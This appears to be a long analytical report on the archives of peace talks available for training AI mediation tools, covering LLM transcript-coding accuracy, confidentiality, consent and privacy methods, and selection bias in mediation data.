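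*The Guardian* said it had authenticated many of the documents, but a genuine document can still be a poor account of a meeting. A US official who had taken part in the 2007–08 talks, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The Palestine Papers*, did not remember people saying some of the words in the minutes. The official suspected that Palestinian staff might have "improved" them afterwards, and objected that newspapers were often describing "preliminary probes" as "offers". The official was an interested participant and admits that this memory may be wrong, but the distinction between probes and offers matters for training. A model that treats every probe as an offer will learn to expect far larger and earlier concessions than parties actually make.

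Governments also publish records, usually decades later. The US State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States* includes a few dozen American documents from the Camp David summit of 1978, where President Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel. They are available online as machine-readable text. But Carter held some of the crucial meetings without a notetaker, and historians know about those mainly from the participants' notes and memoirs.

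The State Department commissioned an internal history of the 1995 Dayton talks, which ended the war in Bosnia, while memories were fresh. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published a declassified version in 2005. The history draws on American documents and interviews with American participants, so it reconstructs one delegation's experience rather than providing minutes of the talks.

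In 2014, two years before the final agreement, the Colombian government and the FARC released their joint drafts on three agenda items. The government later published several volumes of documents from the talks in Havana. Readers can compare the drafts with the final text, but not with the proposals each side gave up. Norway and Cuba were guarantors of the talks rather than formal mediators, so even a complete record might contain few examples of what an AI mediator has to learn.

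Memoirs and oral histories supply some of what minutes lack, especially the mediator's reasons. Carter, Mitchell and Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator at Dayton, all wrote books about their talks. But memoirists know how the talks ended, and they tend to choose the moments that led there and forget the weeks spent on ideas that failed. They also tend to credit their own decisions for the outcome, so a model trained on their books would learn that bold mediators succeed.

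Leaked papers have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their writers did not know how the talks would end, so they recorded proposals that went nowhere. But they worked for one side and often had a reason to make their own negotiators look firm, and whoever leaked the papers may have chosen which to release. The two kinds of source are most useful together. If a mediator's memoir and a hostile party's minutes agree on what happened in a meeting, their account is probably right.

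| Record | Who wrote it | Size | How complete | Can a machine read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, 2018–19 | The mediators' notetaker | 14 sessions, 177,789 words | Arguments in the sessions, nothing on private contacts | Yes, but unpublished |
| Northern Ireland, 1990–92 | The talks secretariat, with some participants' notes | 306 sessions, 370 documents | Joint and separate meetings, but no British-Irish discussions | Partly, as structured data and scans |
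| Northern Ireland, 1996–98 | The independent chairmen's notetakers | 12 delegations, 115 people | Model unfinished in 2025 | Mostly scans |
| Palestine Papers, 1999–2010 | Palestinian officials and lawyers | 1,684 documents, 275 of them minutes | One side's files | PDFs, mostly in English |
| Camp David, 1978 | US officials | A few dozen documents | Little on the leaders' private meetings | Yes, as web text |
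| Dayton, 1995 | State Department historians | One long study | American side, partly from interviews | PDF |
| Colombia, 2012–16 | The government and the FARC | Several volumes | Mostly statements, drafts and agreed texts | PDFs, in Spanish |

### How reliably a model can label transcripts

Before anyone can train a system on such records, someone has to mark which sentences are offers, threats or proposals about procedure. This coding takes people months, so a language model that did it well would make small archives much more useful.

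Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts*, set out to code transcripts with a language model. They started with 47 codes but had to drop lying, omission and extreme opening demands, because nobody can recognise these from a transcript without knowing each side's private instructions. After merging others, they had 19 codes and 770 example sentences. By late 2023, a language model that had seen the definitions and most of the examples coded 96 percent of the sentences correctly.

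The team then tested the model on four transcripts of people negotiating, and it matched the human coders only 30 percent of the time. Real speech is broken and ambiguous, and the human coders had used context to interpret it. The model's performance recovered when the team switched to a 13-code scheme and gave it five transcripts that people had already coded. It matched the human coders on 73 percent of the speech in 70 transcripts of the same exercise, and on 65 percent in two different exercises. A second model reached 75 percent, as Friedman reported at a conference of Harvard's Program on Negotiation (2025).

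Some of the mismatches were the humans' mistakes. Friedman and colleagues took 100 of them and asked new coders to choose between the two codes without knowing which was the machine's. The new coders preferred the machine's 68 percent of the time. If every matching code is correct, the model was right about 91 percent of the time (73 + 0.68 × 27) and the original human coders about 82 percent. Both figures are probably a little high, because two coders can agree and be wrong, and sometimes neither code fits.

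Raw percentages can mislead when a code is rare. If two coders each mark 5 percent of statements as threats, completely at random, they will still agree about 90 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Many researchers call anything above 0.6 substantial.

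Current models agree with human coders about as well as human coders agree with one another. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (2026), Baranski, Cooper and Lee had models and research assistants code messages from three published experiments. The average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the assistants, compared with 0.682 between the assistants and the original human coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found similar agreement for capable models, even when the models follow the long instructions written for the original studies. For negotiation strategies, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.67 among three human annotators and an average agreement of 0.62 between the model and humans.

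Agreement varies widely between codes, which the averages don't show. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a test on 40 rounds of negotiation games, kappa was 0.79 for threatening language but only 0.30 for whether one negotiator had corrected a misunderstanding and the other had taken it in. Even the 0.79 is uncertain, because the human coders found threats in only two of the 40 rounds and the model in three.

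Baranski and colleagues also found that models made systematic errors when a group had developed its own shorthand, and that explaining the terms in the instructions made these errors less common. Peace talks are full of such shorthand. The Yemeni speaker who opposed a presidential council appealed to "frameworks", probably meaning the few earlier agreements and UN decisions that the government's side treated as binding. A coder who didn't know that would miss the main point of the objection.

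None of these tests used peace talks, and most of the transcripts come from games and classroom exercises without a mediator. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025) add in *NLP for Social Good* that political sensitivity and disagreement among experts make it hard to produce the human labels that guide a model in work on conflict. But few coded transcripts are needed. Friedman and colleagues used five as examples and suggest another 10 to 15 to check the results. The Yemen archive has 14 sessions, just short of the minimum total of 15.

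A model could therefore code a mediator's archive for offers, threats and procedural proposals at a reasonable cost, provided that people who know the conflict write the instructions and check a sample. Even a better model couldn't identify bluffs, deliberate omissions or the mediator's reasons, because nobody wrote down the evidence. People who attended the talks would have to add it, preferably while they still remember.

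## Confidentiality and permission to use the record

Most notes from peace talks stay closed because the speakers expected nobody outside the talks to read them. According to Arana-Catania and colleagues, mediators usually keep such data confidential, if they record the talks at all. A developer who finds a good set of notes still needs permission to use them, and there are serious reasons to refuse it.

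### What secrecy does

Secrecy lets a leader find out what a concession would bring in return before having to defend it in public. If the idea fails, both sides can deny that anyone raised it. In November 1993 the British prime minister, John Major, told the House of Commons that talking to Gerry Adams and the Provisional IRA would turn his stomach. His government already had a secret channel to the IRA, which a newspaper revealed later that month. Major could hardly have kept the channel open for long if the public had known about it from the start.

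Exposure can also force a negotiator out. Saeb Erekat resigned as chief Palestinian negotiator in February 2011, a few weeks after the Palestine Papers appeared, when an inquiry traced the leak to his office. In the 2021 version of their study, Arana-Catania and colleagues cite a UN report's warning that leaks can also undo a mediator's work in building trust.

A simple inequality shows how sensitive a leader might be to this risk. Let p be the chance that an offer leads to an agreement and G what the leader would gain from one. Let q be the chance that a failed offer becomes public, and L what that would cost. The offer is worth making if

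pG > (1 − p)qL.

Suppose a leader's offer has a one in five chance of success, and exposure would do twice as much harm as an agreement would do good. The leader should make the offer only if the risk of a leak after a failed offer is below 12.5 percent. If that risk rose from 10 to 15 percent, the leader would not make the offer.

The argument against using records of peace talks for AI is that it would make what negotiators say more likely to be disclosed, or make them think so. They might then read out prepared speeches or insist on meeting without a notetaker, which would make future records less useful to everyone, including the mediator's own staff.

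The usual reply is that archives already open old records to historians, and diplomats keep taking notes even though they know this. Time reduces L, since most of the leaders concerned have retired or died. This reply is good for files that are already public, because a model that reads them exposes very little that a historian couldn't.

It is less convincing for recent talks. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024) quotes a negotiator whose organisation was facing the same people as 20 years earlier. Another wanted data on a government's past decisions to predict its position. A party could reasonably fear its record being used this way, even if the record contained nothing embarrassing. With a model, an opponent could work out in minutes when a delegation tends to give way, which might take a historian months.

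### Who can give permission

The United Nations' mediation guidance lists confidentiality among the things that help win the parties' consent. It doesn't cover when notes may be used for software, so archive rules matter more in practice. Under a 2007 bulletin from the UN Secretary-General, records marked "confidential" open after 20 years. Officials review "strictly confidential" records at 20 years and, if they keep them closed, every five years after that. Britain also opens most government records after 20 years, and a 2009 US executive order sets a default of 25 years for declassification. Both countries make exceptions for material that could harm foreign relations, which includes much of the material from mediation. Private mediators set their own rules.

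On a 20-year release schedule, notes from the talks that produced the Good Friday Agreement would already be open, but notes from the 2018 Yemen talks would stay closed until 2038. A developer who relied only on open files would therefore train a model on negotiations that were at least 20 years old.

Permission to read a file does not always include permission to train on it. Someone may still own the copyright, and EU data protection law treats a person's political opinions as sensitive, with exceptions for research and archives. The organisation that employs the notetaker may control the notes, but the delegates spoke to a mediator and may never have imagined that their words would be used to train an AI. The organisation could lawfully permit training and still break its promise to them. A developer should ask for the parties' consent as well as the owner's, and tell the notetaker, whose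 name and private judgements may be in the file.

Permission can also be partial. The organisation behind the Yemen dialogues let Arana-Catania and colleagues analyse its notes internally but not publish them. The researchers attribute this restriction to the high stakes, the sensitive topics and the possible effect on ongoing talks. They refer requests for the data to International IDEA, the intergovernmental body that supplied it. The restriction protected the delegates without preventing the research, but other teams can't check the results or try a newer model on the same notes unless International IDEA agrees.

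### The Belfast Project

Boston College promised the people interviewed for its Belfast Project more confidentiality than it could deliver. Between 2001 and 2006, the project taped interviews with former members of the IRA and of loyalist paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. They were recalling the conflict rather than negotiating, but like participants in confidential talks, they relied on a promise that their words would be kept private.

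According to the First Circuit's *In re* (2012), the first of two rulings by the federal appeals court in Boston, the college's librarian warned the project's director before it began that the college might be unable to refuse a court order. The director's contract therefore required the college to guarantee confidentiality to interviewees only "to the extent American law allows". But the forms that the interviewees signed omitted those words and gave each interviewee the final say over release until they died.

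The other precautions were sensible. The project used code letters instead of names, and only the librarian and the director could see the key. The organisers also decided to keep the tapes in the United States because they thought Belfast was unsafe.

In 2011 the US government subpoenaed the interviews under a treaty with Britain, whose authorities were investigating the 1972 abduction and killing of Jean McConville. Courthouse News reported that the college argued early release could lead to retaliation against the participants. The First Circuit accepted that enforcing the subpoenas might discourage such research, but held that researchers could not veto a criminal investigation. It called the situation "clearly avoidable", because the college had known the limits of its promise.

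Perhaps the college could have avoided misleading people only by having no archive. The librarian said under oath that it was doubtful that any paramilitary would have taken part without the assurances. Mediators who explain the legal limits honestly may also find that some delegates refuse to be recorded, and they should accept those refusals.

In January 2012, before the appeals court's first ruling, a trial judge who had read more than 170 interviews in private ordered the college to hand over 85. On appeal, the First Circuit's *In re* (2013) cut this to 11, because the others contained nothing relevant to the McConville case. The trial judge had ordered the release of all 42 interviews with a person known as "Z", of which two were relevant. The judge had also ordered the release of an interview with "P" because college staff had mislabelled it on the cover sheet as one with "R", a mistake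 the appeals court caught.

In 2014 the college ended the project and offered to return the interviews to living participants who asked for them. A peace-talks archive that broke its confidentiality promises could lose its records in the same way.

Minutes of a discussion about a constitution are less likely than a former fighter's memories to contain evidence of a murder, so the police have less reason to want them. Their legal protection also depends on who holds them. A 1946 convention bars the states that have joined it from searching or seizing the UN's archives. Universities and AI companies have no such protection for their files. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. A mediator who pastes notes into an outside chat service relies on a promise that a court can override, as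 the Belfast interviewees did.

### What negotiators already do with AI tools

Some negotiators paste such material in anyway. Ma and colleagues interviewed 13 people experienced in negotiating access for humanitarian aid in conflict zones. The interviewers showed them a video of GPT-4 filling in a standard form for analysing the other side's demands and motives, then asked about its uses and risks.

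Confidentiality was one of the negotiators' main worries, but it did not always determine what they did. One was "very worried" about it at first, but found ChatGPT easy and useful and became comfortable giving it transcripts of discussions to summarise, though not confidential documents or security protocols. By this account, the negotiator's confidence came from the tool's usefulness rather than from evidence that it was safe. Another said that their employer's guidance was "still very vague and very broad".

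The negotiators also wanted to learn from one another's cases. One complained that organisations lose their knowledge of how earlier negotiations went, and that confidentiality stops them from sharing it. This negotiator wanted a collection of past strategies as well as outcomes, with the context removed. Another pointed out that trainers already disguise real cases by writing "country A". But this second negotiator's team had once tried to use colleagues' experience of supposedly similar negotiations and found it unrealistic for its own situation. Removing the context protects people, but it can remove the details that show whether a case is relevant.

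A sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common this is, and negotiating access for an aid convoy is different from mediating a peace settlement. Still, if a mission bans AI tools without offering a safe alternative, some of its staff will probably use unsafe tools anyway.

### Technical protection and its limits

Removing names is the easiest precaution but also the weakest, because few people attend peace talks and what they say often identifies them. Arana-Catania and colleagues published an extract in which they call one speaker only "Party Rep. 2". This speaker says "we were against presidential council" and appeals to the existing frameworks, so anyone who followed the talks could make a good guess at which side the speaker represented. Replacing names with code letters has the further weakness that someone must keep the key that links the letters to the names.

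**Retrieval on a local machine** is much safer because both the notes and the model stay on the mediation team's computers. The Yemen researchers chose their word embeddings partly because the mediators could run them on ordinary computers. Ma and colleagues likewise suggest using open models that an organisation can run itself.

The main danger then is that the team's own AI assistant will reveal one side's confidences to the other. Suppose a delegation tells the mediator privately that it would accept four ministries instead of six. An assistant with access to every note might find this remark while helping to draft a proposal for the other side, and include the number. The team should store each delegation's confidences separately and choose which collections the system may search for each task. The team also has to protect its computers from theft and hacking.

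**Fine-tuning** puts the information into the model itself. Training makes the sentences in the archive more probable as output, and a model trained repeatedly on a small archive may memorise parts of it word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early language model, by generating text and checking it. Someone who knows how a delegate talks could start a sentence in that style and see how the model finishes it. If the delegate later withdraws consent, the developer may have to retrain the model without the delegate's words, because deleting the source file doesn't change the model.

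Differential privacy limits this risk mathematically. Let D and D′ be two archives that differ by one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ are small, training without that record would have been almost as likely to produce the same model, so the model can reveal very little about the record. Engineers achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the model at each training step and then adding random noise.

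The difficulty with differential privacy is deciding what counts as one record. Suppose ε is 1 for a single comment and δ is 0. Adding or removing that comment can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. But if a delegate makes the same point in 14 sessions, the limit for those 14 comments together is e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is too high to protect the delegate. The developer could treat everything a delegation said as one record, but in an archive with only a few delegations, the noise needed to hide one of them would obscure most of what the model could learn. Differential privacy works best with thousands of independent contributors, which peace talks don't have.

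**Synthetic copies** are invented talks that resemble the real ones. A model trained on the archive can write them, but it may reproduce memorised passages. People can write them instead, but a distinctive bargain may still identify the case. Changing the bargain as well removes the unusual moves that made the archive valuable. Synthetic copies are useful for checking that software works before it is used on real notes, but they are poor evidence of how real parties react because the reactions are invented.

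With a **sealed archive**, the developer sends the model to the archive instead of receiving the notes. The archive's staff run it on a computer with no outside connection, ask it questions about the talks, mark its answers, and release only the scores. The test is also fairer if the notes have never been public, because the model is unlikely to have trained on them.

Even scores can leak information. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the developer can submit a model as often as it likes. The developer could work out every correct answer in 101 submissions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The archive should therefore limit the number of attempts, report rounded scores and replace its questions periodically. The developer also has to trust the archive with its model and will learn little about why the model failed. An archivist could describe the errors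 in general terms, but each description reveals a little more information.

The methods also differ in whom the parties have to trust, and in whether they can change their minds:

| Method | Whom the parties have to trust | Can a party withdraw its words later? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Everyone who receives a copy | Not from copies already shared |
| Local retrieval | The mediation team and its technicians | Yes, by deleting the file |
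| Fine-tuning | Everyone who can use the model | Usually only by retraining |
| Differential privacy | The engineers who choose ε and define a record | Usually only by retraining |
| Synthetic copies | Whoever checks them against the originals | Not from copies already shared |
| Sealed archive | The archive's staff | Yes, for future tests |

A mediation team that wants help with its own notes should use local retrieval. A sealed archive suits outside developers who want to test a system. Fine-tuning should be limited to public records and to notes whose speakers have agreed to it. None of these methods would stop a court from ordering the release of the original notes.

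### A template for talks now under way

Mediators can avoid some of these problems by planning the record in advance. The spreadsheet from the Yemen project is a start. It has a row for each comment and a separate field for statements shared by several parties, but it doesn't record what the mediator did or why. Arana-Catania and colleagues also wrote a style guide so that software could read future notes.

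The template below adds that information. The example is invented and concerns a dispute over a port.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Date, setting and people present | 4 March, separate meeting with delegation B, two delegates and an interpreter |
| Situation | B refuses to share control of the customs office with A |
| Options considered | Joint control, a UN inspector, or leaving customs until last |
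| Option chosen, and why | A UN inspector, because B seems to object to A's staff and not to inspection |
| Options rejected, and why | Joint control, which B has refused twice; delay, because A won't discuss the airport first |
| Where the idea came from | A delegate from A, in private, on 1 March |
| Expected effect | 60 percent chance that B agrees to discuss it |
| Reaction | B asked for a week, and its lawyer wanted to know who would appoint the inspector |
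| Later check | 11 March: B accepted, on condition that it could reject a nominee |
| Consent | Both delegations allow local retrieval and sealed testing, but not training |
| Release date | Review in 2046, or earlier if both delegations ask |
| Access | Envoy and two named advisers |

The mediator should fill in the expected effect before the meeting. Otherwise hindsight will distort the entry, as it does in memoirs. A rough percentage is enough, and many entries together will show how well the mediator predicts reactions.

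Ma and colleagues warn that negotiators may find more systematic note-taking a burden. One entry for each important move, dictated in ten minutes after the meeting, is more realistic than an entry for every comment.

The most useful fields are also the most dangerous to disclose. B might reject the proposal if it learned that the inspector was A's idea, and A could bargain harder if it saw the mediator's estimate of B's resistance. The team should therefore store the mediator's reasoning separately from the ordinary minutes, with fewer readers and stronger encryption. Some remarks will be too sensitive to write down, and the team should mark these omissions in the record so that nobody later mistakes them for inaction.

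The consent form should ask separately about keeping the notes, searching them locally, testing models in a sealed archive, training models and publishing. A delegation may accept the first three and refuse the others. The form that the delegates themselves sign should also explain that a court might order disclosure. It is best to ask before recording starts and again after the talks end, when the delegates know what they said. If a delegation has split or dissolved by then, nobody can speak for it, and the narrower permission from the start of the talks should stand.

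A release date set only as a number of years can be too early if the same leaders are still fighting. When the date arrives, the archive should check whether the conflict has ended and whether the people in the notes could still come to harm. It also needs a named custodian who will still be there to do this, because an envoy's office may close long before 2046.

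## Which conflicts and talks are missing from the record

Even if every mediator shared their notes, a model would still learn from an unrepresentative set of conflicts. A conflict enters the record only if an outsider offers to mediate, the parties accept, hold talks and sign a text, and an archive obtains, translates and codes that text. Conflicts drop out at every step, and those that remain differ systematically from the rest, a problem called selection bias.

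### From a war to a row of data

Many datasets follow a conflict only in years with at least 25 battle deaths. The separatist war in Casamance, in southern Senegal, fell below that level six times between 1990 and 2004 (Arı, 2022, *Peace Negotiations in Civil Conflicts*), so these datasets miss talks over Casamance in 1991, 1996 and 2002, including two days in Banjul that The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau mediated. Violence may have been low in those years because the parties were talking, so the threshold can exclude some of the more successful talks.

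Arı's own dataset follows each government and armed group until the group disappears or the two sign a comprehensive peace agreement. It therefore drops Casamance after the 2004 agreement and misses later diplomacy. In 2025, for example, the government and a rebel faction reaffirmed their commitment to peace, according to Escola de Cultura de Pau's *Peace negotiations in Africa*.

Mediation records omit wars that no outsider wants to mediate and wars in which a party refuses mediation. Governments often refuse because talks would give rebels recognition. India, Bangladesh and Myanmar have historically distrusted outside mediators, even when they were willing to negotiate with rebels themselves, so a model trained on mediation records will learn little about their wars.

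Arı's data cover 305 armed groups in 79 countries. A government and a group held formal talks in only 27 percent of the years when they could have. The share reached 48 percent in 1992 and fell to 14 percent by 2010, so a model trained on records of talks probably learns too much from the years just after the Cold War. Arı leaves out secret talks because knowledge of them depends on journalists and on when secret services release their papers. Even the participants may be unsure what took place. When an envoy of King Juan Carlos met the Basque group ETA in 1975, ETA's negotiators did not know whether he really spoke for the king.

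**Signature.** Most failed talks are missing from the record because they never produced a signed agreement. Arı found 2,183 instances of negotiation but only 99 comprehensive peace agreements, or one for every 22. Some of the other talks produced interim texts, but many left no agreement to archive. Badanjak confirms that PA-X does not collect failed talks.

PA-X also misses deals that nobody wrote down or published. In 2020 and 2021 its team found about 2.5 informal or one-sided ceasefires for every formal written one. Another project listed more than 2,000 ceasefires for a period in which PA-X had 891 agreements that included a ceasefire. Governments also make peace by law or decree. Only 115 of the 289 amnesty processes in a related dataset came about through a peace agreement.

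PA-X's collection of 396 local agreements includes only those whose text the team could get. It is therefore "neither exhaustive of all local negotiation practices, nor clearly representative of them", according to PeaceRep's *PA-X Data Files* (2026). An oral truce between two villages, for example, would be missing because it has no text. Badanjak adds that the recent growth in recorded local agreements may partly reflect better collecting. A model could easily treat that growth as a change in how people make peace.

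PA-X also adds some agreements late. Fifty of those added in its latest version date from before 2025, so the record of the most recent years is probably the least complete.

**Translation and coding.** PA-X translates every agreement, so it loses few because of language. Language matters more in searches for the talks themselves. Arı searched a news database for English words such as "dialogue" and "talks", and probably missed some meetings that only the local press reported. Coding then removes anything the coding manual doesn't cover.

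### Too few failures, and too much Colombia

A shortage of records from failed talks is especially harmful to a system meant to learn what works. Suppose mediators made one kind of proposal in 200 rounds of talks and reached agreement in 20 percent of them, and made another kind in 100 rounds and reached agreement in 40 percent. If archives kept papers from 90 percent of the successful rounds but only 5 percent of the failed ones, the success rates in the surviving records would be about 82 percent for the first kind and 92 percent for the second.

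The archives would then hold 36 successes and 8 failures for the first kind of proposal (an 82 percent success rate), and 36 successes and 3 failures for the second (92 percent). A model trained on these records would predict that almost any proposal will work and that the second kind works only slightly more often than the first, when it actually works twice as often.

A test built from the same archives wouldn't catch the mistake. A model that always predicted an agreement would be right in 87 percent of the rounds with surviving records, although only 27 percent of all the rounds succeeded. Minutes of failed negotiations, such as Northern Ireland's Brooke–Mayhew talks, are therefore unusually valuable.

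The surviving texts come mostly from a few places. Colombia's 30 agreements and eastern Congo's 11 made up 41 of the 63 signed in 2025. According to PeaceRep, another five came from Thailand and Cambodia and four from talks on Gaza, which left 13 for the rest of the world. Escola de Cultura de Pau counted 53 peace processes and negotiations that year. The two organisations define a process differently, but 13 texts can represent at most 13 processes, so probably at least half of the 53 produced no agreement recorded in PA-X that year.

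A large number of agreements also does not mean that talks are going well. Eight of the 11 agreements from eastern Congo were between the Congolese and Rwandan governments, but Escola de Cultura de Pau concluded that the Qatari-US initiative between the two had failed, while the offensive by Rwanda and the M23 rebels continued. A model that measured success by the number of agreements would rank eastern Congo among the year's most successful cases.

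### How selection can reverse a result

Selection also distorts comparisons between conflicts with and without a mediator. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conflicts, half are easy to settle and half are hard. Without a mediator, 60 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones would settle. Mediation would raise both rates by 10 percentage points.

If mediators take 400 hard conflicts and 100 easy ones, 120 of the hard and 70 of the easy settle, which is 190 out of 500, or 38 percent. The conflicts without a mediator are mostly easy, and 52 percent of them settle. If mediators instead take 400 easy conflicts and 100 hard ones, 62 percent of the mediated conflicts settle, compared with 28 percent of the unmediated ones.

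| Conflicts that mediators take | Settled with a mediator | Settled without | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hard, 100 easy | 38% | 52% | −14 points | +10 points |
| 400 easy, 100 hard | 62% | 28% | +34 points | +10 points |

A model trained on the first set of conflicts would advise against mediation, and one trained on the second would greatly overrate it. Adding more conflicts selected in the same way would make each model more confident without correcting its error.

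### Who gets a mediator

Most of the research suggests that mediators get the hard cases. In *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, Gartner and Bercovitch (2006) analysed more than 1,400 settlements of international conflicts, using a selection model and hazard analysis, which estimates the risk at each point in time that a surviving settlement will collapse. Mediated settlements were more likely to be short-lived. Gartner and Bercovitch attribute this to the difficulty of the disputes that reach mediators, and argue that mediation itself helps settlements last by resolving the underlying issues. The pattern did not hold when nonstate actors were involved, which is important here because most of the agreements in PA-X come from civil wars.

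In *Stepping Into the Fray*, Greig (2005) analysed when enduring rivals requested mediation, when outsiders offered it and when it took place. Greig found that the conditions that lead to mediation differ from those earlier research had linked to its success, and that the difference was especially clear for outsiders' offers. A model therefore shouldn't treat mediators' involvement as a sign that the moment was right.

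Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that potential mediators who are likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become involved. The argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective, for which Beber offers qualitative evidence. If the argument is right, the record understates how effective a well-chosen outside mediator could be.

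Democracies seem to choose less deadly wars than other mediators do. *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021) pairs each year of each civil war since 1946 with every country that could have mediated. Of the 294,807 combinations, 0.14 percent led to mediation. In a war with about 20 deaths in a year, a democracy was about 0.1 percentage points more likely to mediate than another state, which is a large difference compared with the overall rate. The difference disappeared above roughly 500 to 1,000 deaths a year.

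The paper's explanation is that voters punish leaders for failed mediation, so democratic leaders avoid wars where failure is likely. It cites Norway's concern for its reputation as a mediator after full-scale war returned to Sri Lanka in 2006. The statistics don't test this motive directly, but they cast doubt on the idea that democracies are better mediators, because democracies may simply have had easier cases.

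The United Nations has the opposite problem. Pospieszna and Schneider (2017) note in *Dispute or Mediator?* that it often takes over after states have given up, as in El Salvador, Angola and Mozambique. A model that compared success rates without allowing for this could rate UN envoys as less skilled than a democracy's diplomats, and recommend the diplomats for a war they would never have agreed to mediate.

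Researchers still disagree about which features of a war attract mediators, even when they use versions of the same dataset. Pospieszna and Schneider find that mediation is more common in less populous countries and that battle deaths make no clear difference. The 2021 paper finds more mediation in more populous countries and, with other factors held constant, in deadlier wars. One study counts each war as a case, while the other counts each possible mediator in each year. A developer correcting for selection would get different weights from the two studies.

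The timing of an invitation also affects how effective a mediator looks. Parties who invite one when their own talks are already going well make the mediator look more effective than they were, and parties who wait until their talks have failed make the mediator look less effective. Arı records talks with and without a mediator in the same dataset so that researchers can tell these sequences apart. But even a full history of the talks doesn't show what the parties expected when they decided whether to invite a mediator. *Politics by means other than war*, a dissertation on mediation, warns that parties make this choice with the likely outcome in mind, so a simple comparison of outcomes is misleading.

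### How a selection model works

A selection model estimates who gets a mediator and who succeeds at the same time. For each war, let z be the known features that affect whether mediation takes place, and x those that affect whether it succeeds. Mediation takes place if

zγ + u > 0,

and it succeeds if

xβ + e > 0.

The researcher estimates the weights γ and β from the data. The terms u and e stand for everything the researcher can't observe, such as a rebel leader's private wish to settle. The researcher assumes that both terms follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and estimates the correlation between them, ρ. If ρ is 0, the hidden reasons for getting a mediator are unrelated to success, and the researcher can study the mediated wars on their own. If ρ is negative, the hidden features that attract mediators also make success less likely.

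Among wars that did get a mediator, the average value of e is

ρ · φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ),

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ(zγ) is the predicted chance of mediation. Suppose ρ is −0.5. For wars with a 90 percent chance of getting a mediator, the average is about −0.10. For wars with only a 10 percent chance, it is about −0.88. A war that gets a mediator against the odds probably has some serious hidden difficulty, so the model makes a larger allowance for it.

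Pospieszna and Schneider applied this method to civil wars between 1945 and 2004. To analyze success, they used 281 mediations and 207 cases without mediation, and counted a partial settlement or an agreement on process as success. They estimated ρ at about −0.5, which fits the view that mediators get harder cases. But the estimate is imprecise, and the correlation was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only two of the four versions of the model.

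Mediators who controlled the procedure or pressed the parties did better than those who only passed messages. The estimated difference would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 64 percent. Mediation that a state initiated did worse than other mediation.

These results depend on a strong assumption. To separate selection from success reliably, a researcher needs at least one variable that affects whether mediation takes place but has no other effect on whether it succeeds. Without one, the separation depends only on the assumed shape of the normal curve. Pospieszna and Schneider used characteristics of the conflict and the country as such variables, including the length of the war. They therefore assumed that once mediation begins, a twenty-year war is no harder to settle than a one-year war with the same kind of mediation, which is hard to believe. They also used population and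 income figures from 2004, even for wars that had ended decades earlier.

A better variable would be unrelated to the war, such as whether the region's usual mediator was busy with another crisis. Even that could fail if the mediator sent a junior team instead of staying away.

The model's purpose is also narrower than its name suggests, because it uses outcomes only from wars that had a mediator. It can be used to compare ways of mediating, but not to find out whether mediation is better than none. To find that out, a researcher would also need to know how the other wars ended and make further assumptions about what a mediator would have changed.

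### Which corrections help

**Weighting** works well if researchers can measure what made a conflict hard. They weight each conflict by 1 divided by its probability of getting the treatment it received, either mediation or no mediation. In the first version of the 1,000-conflict example, a hard conflict has an 80 percent chance of getting a mediator and an easy one has a 20 percent chance. Each of the 400 mediated hard conflicts therefore counts as 1.25 conflicts, and each of the 100 mediated easy conflicts counts as 5. Both groups now count as 500, and the settlement rate with mediation is 50 percent. The same calculation gives 40 percent without mediation, so the estimate matches the true effect of 10 percentage points.

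Nobody knows exactly which conflicts are hard, and even small errors in measuring difficulty can distort the estimated effect of mediation. Suppose researchers label 90 percent of the hard conflicts and 90 percent of the easy ones correctly, and weight by those labels. Mediation then seems to reduce the settlement rate by about 1 point. If they label only 75 percent of each correctly, it seems to reduce the rate by about 10 points. Battle deaths and the length of a war are probably much less accurate measures of difficulty than that.

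Weighting also fails when one group has no cases. If mediators took every hard conflict, there would be no unmediated hard conflicts to compare them with. Similarly, a developer can give each peace process equal weight so that Colombia's 30 texts don't dominate the training data, but weighting can't add a process that left no text.

Giving more weight to the surviving failures can partly correct for the shortage, provided the developer knows how many failed rounds are missing. In the earlier example, each surviving failure would count as 20. But the three failures for the better proposal would stand for 60 rounds, even though they may have survived in the record because they were unusually dramatic.

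**Bounds** require fewer assumptions. In the first version of the example, 38 percent of the mediated half settled. Nobody knows what mediation would have done for the other half, so if every conflict had a mediator, the overall settlement rate could be anything from 19 to 69 percent. With no mediation, it could be anything from 26 to 76 percent. The effect of mediation therefore lies between −57 and +43 percentage points, a range too wide to guide anyone.

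Further assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. If the mediated conflicts were at least as hard to settle as the others, the lower limit rises to −14 points, the apparent effect in the simple comparison. If mediation never prevents a settlement, the limit rises to zero. Bounds let readers see how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

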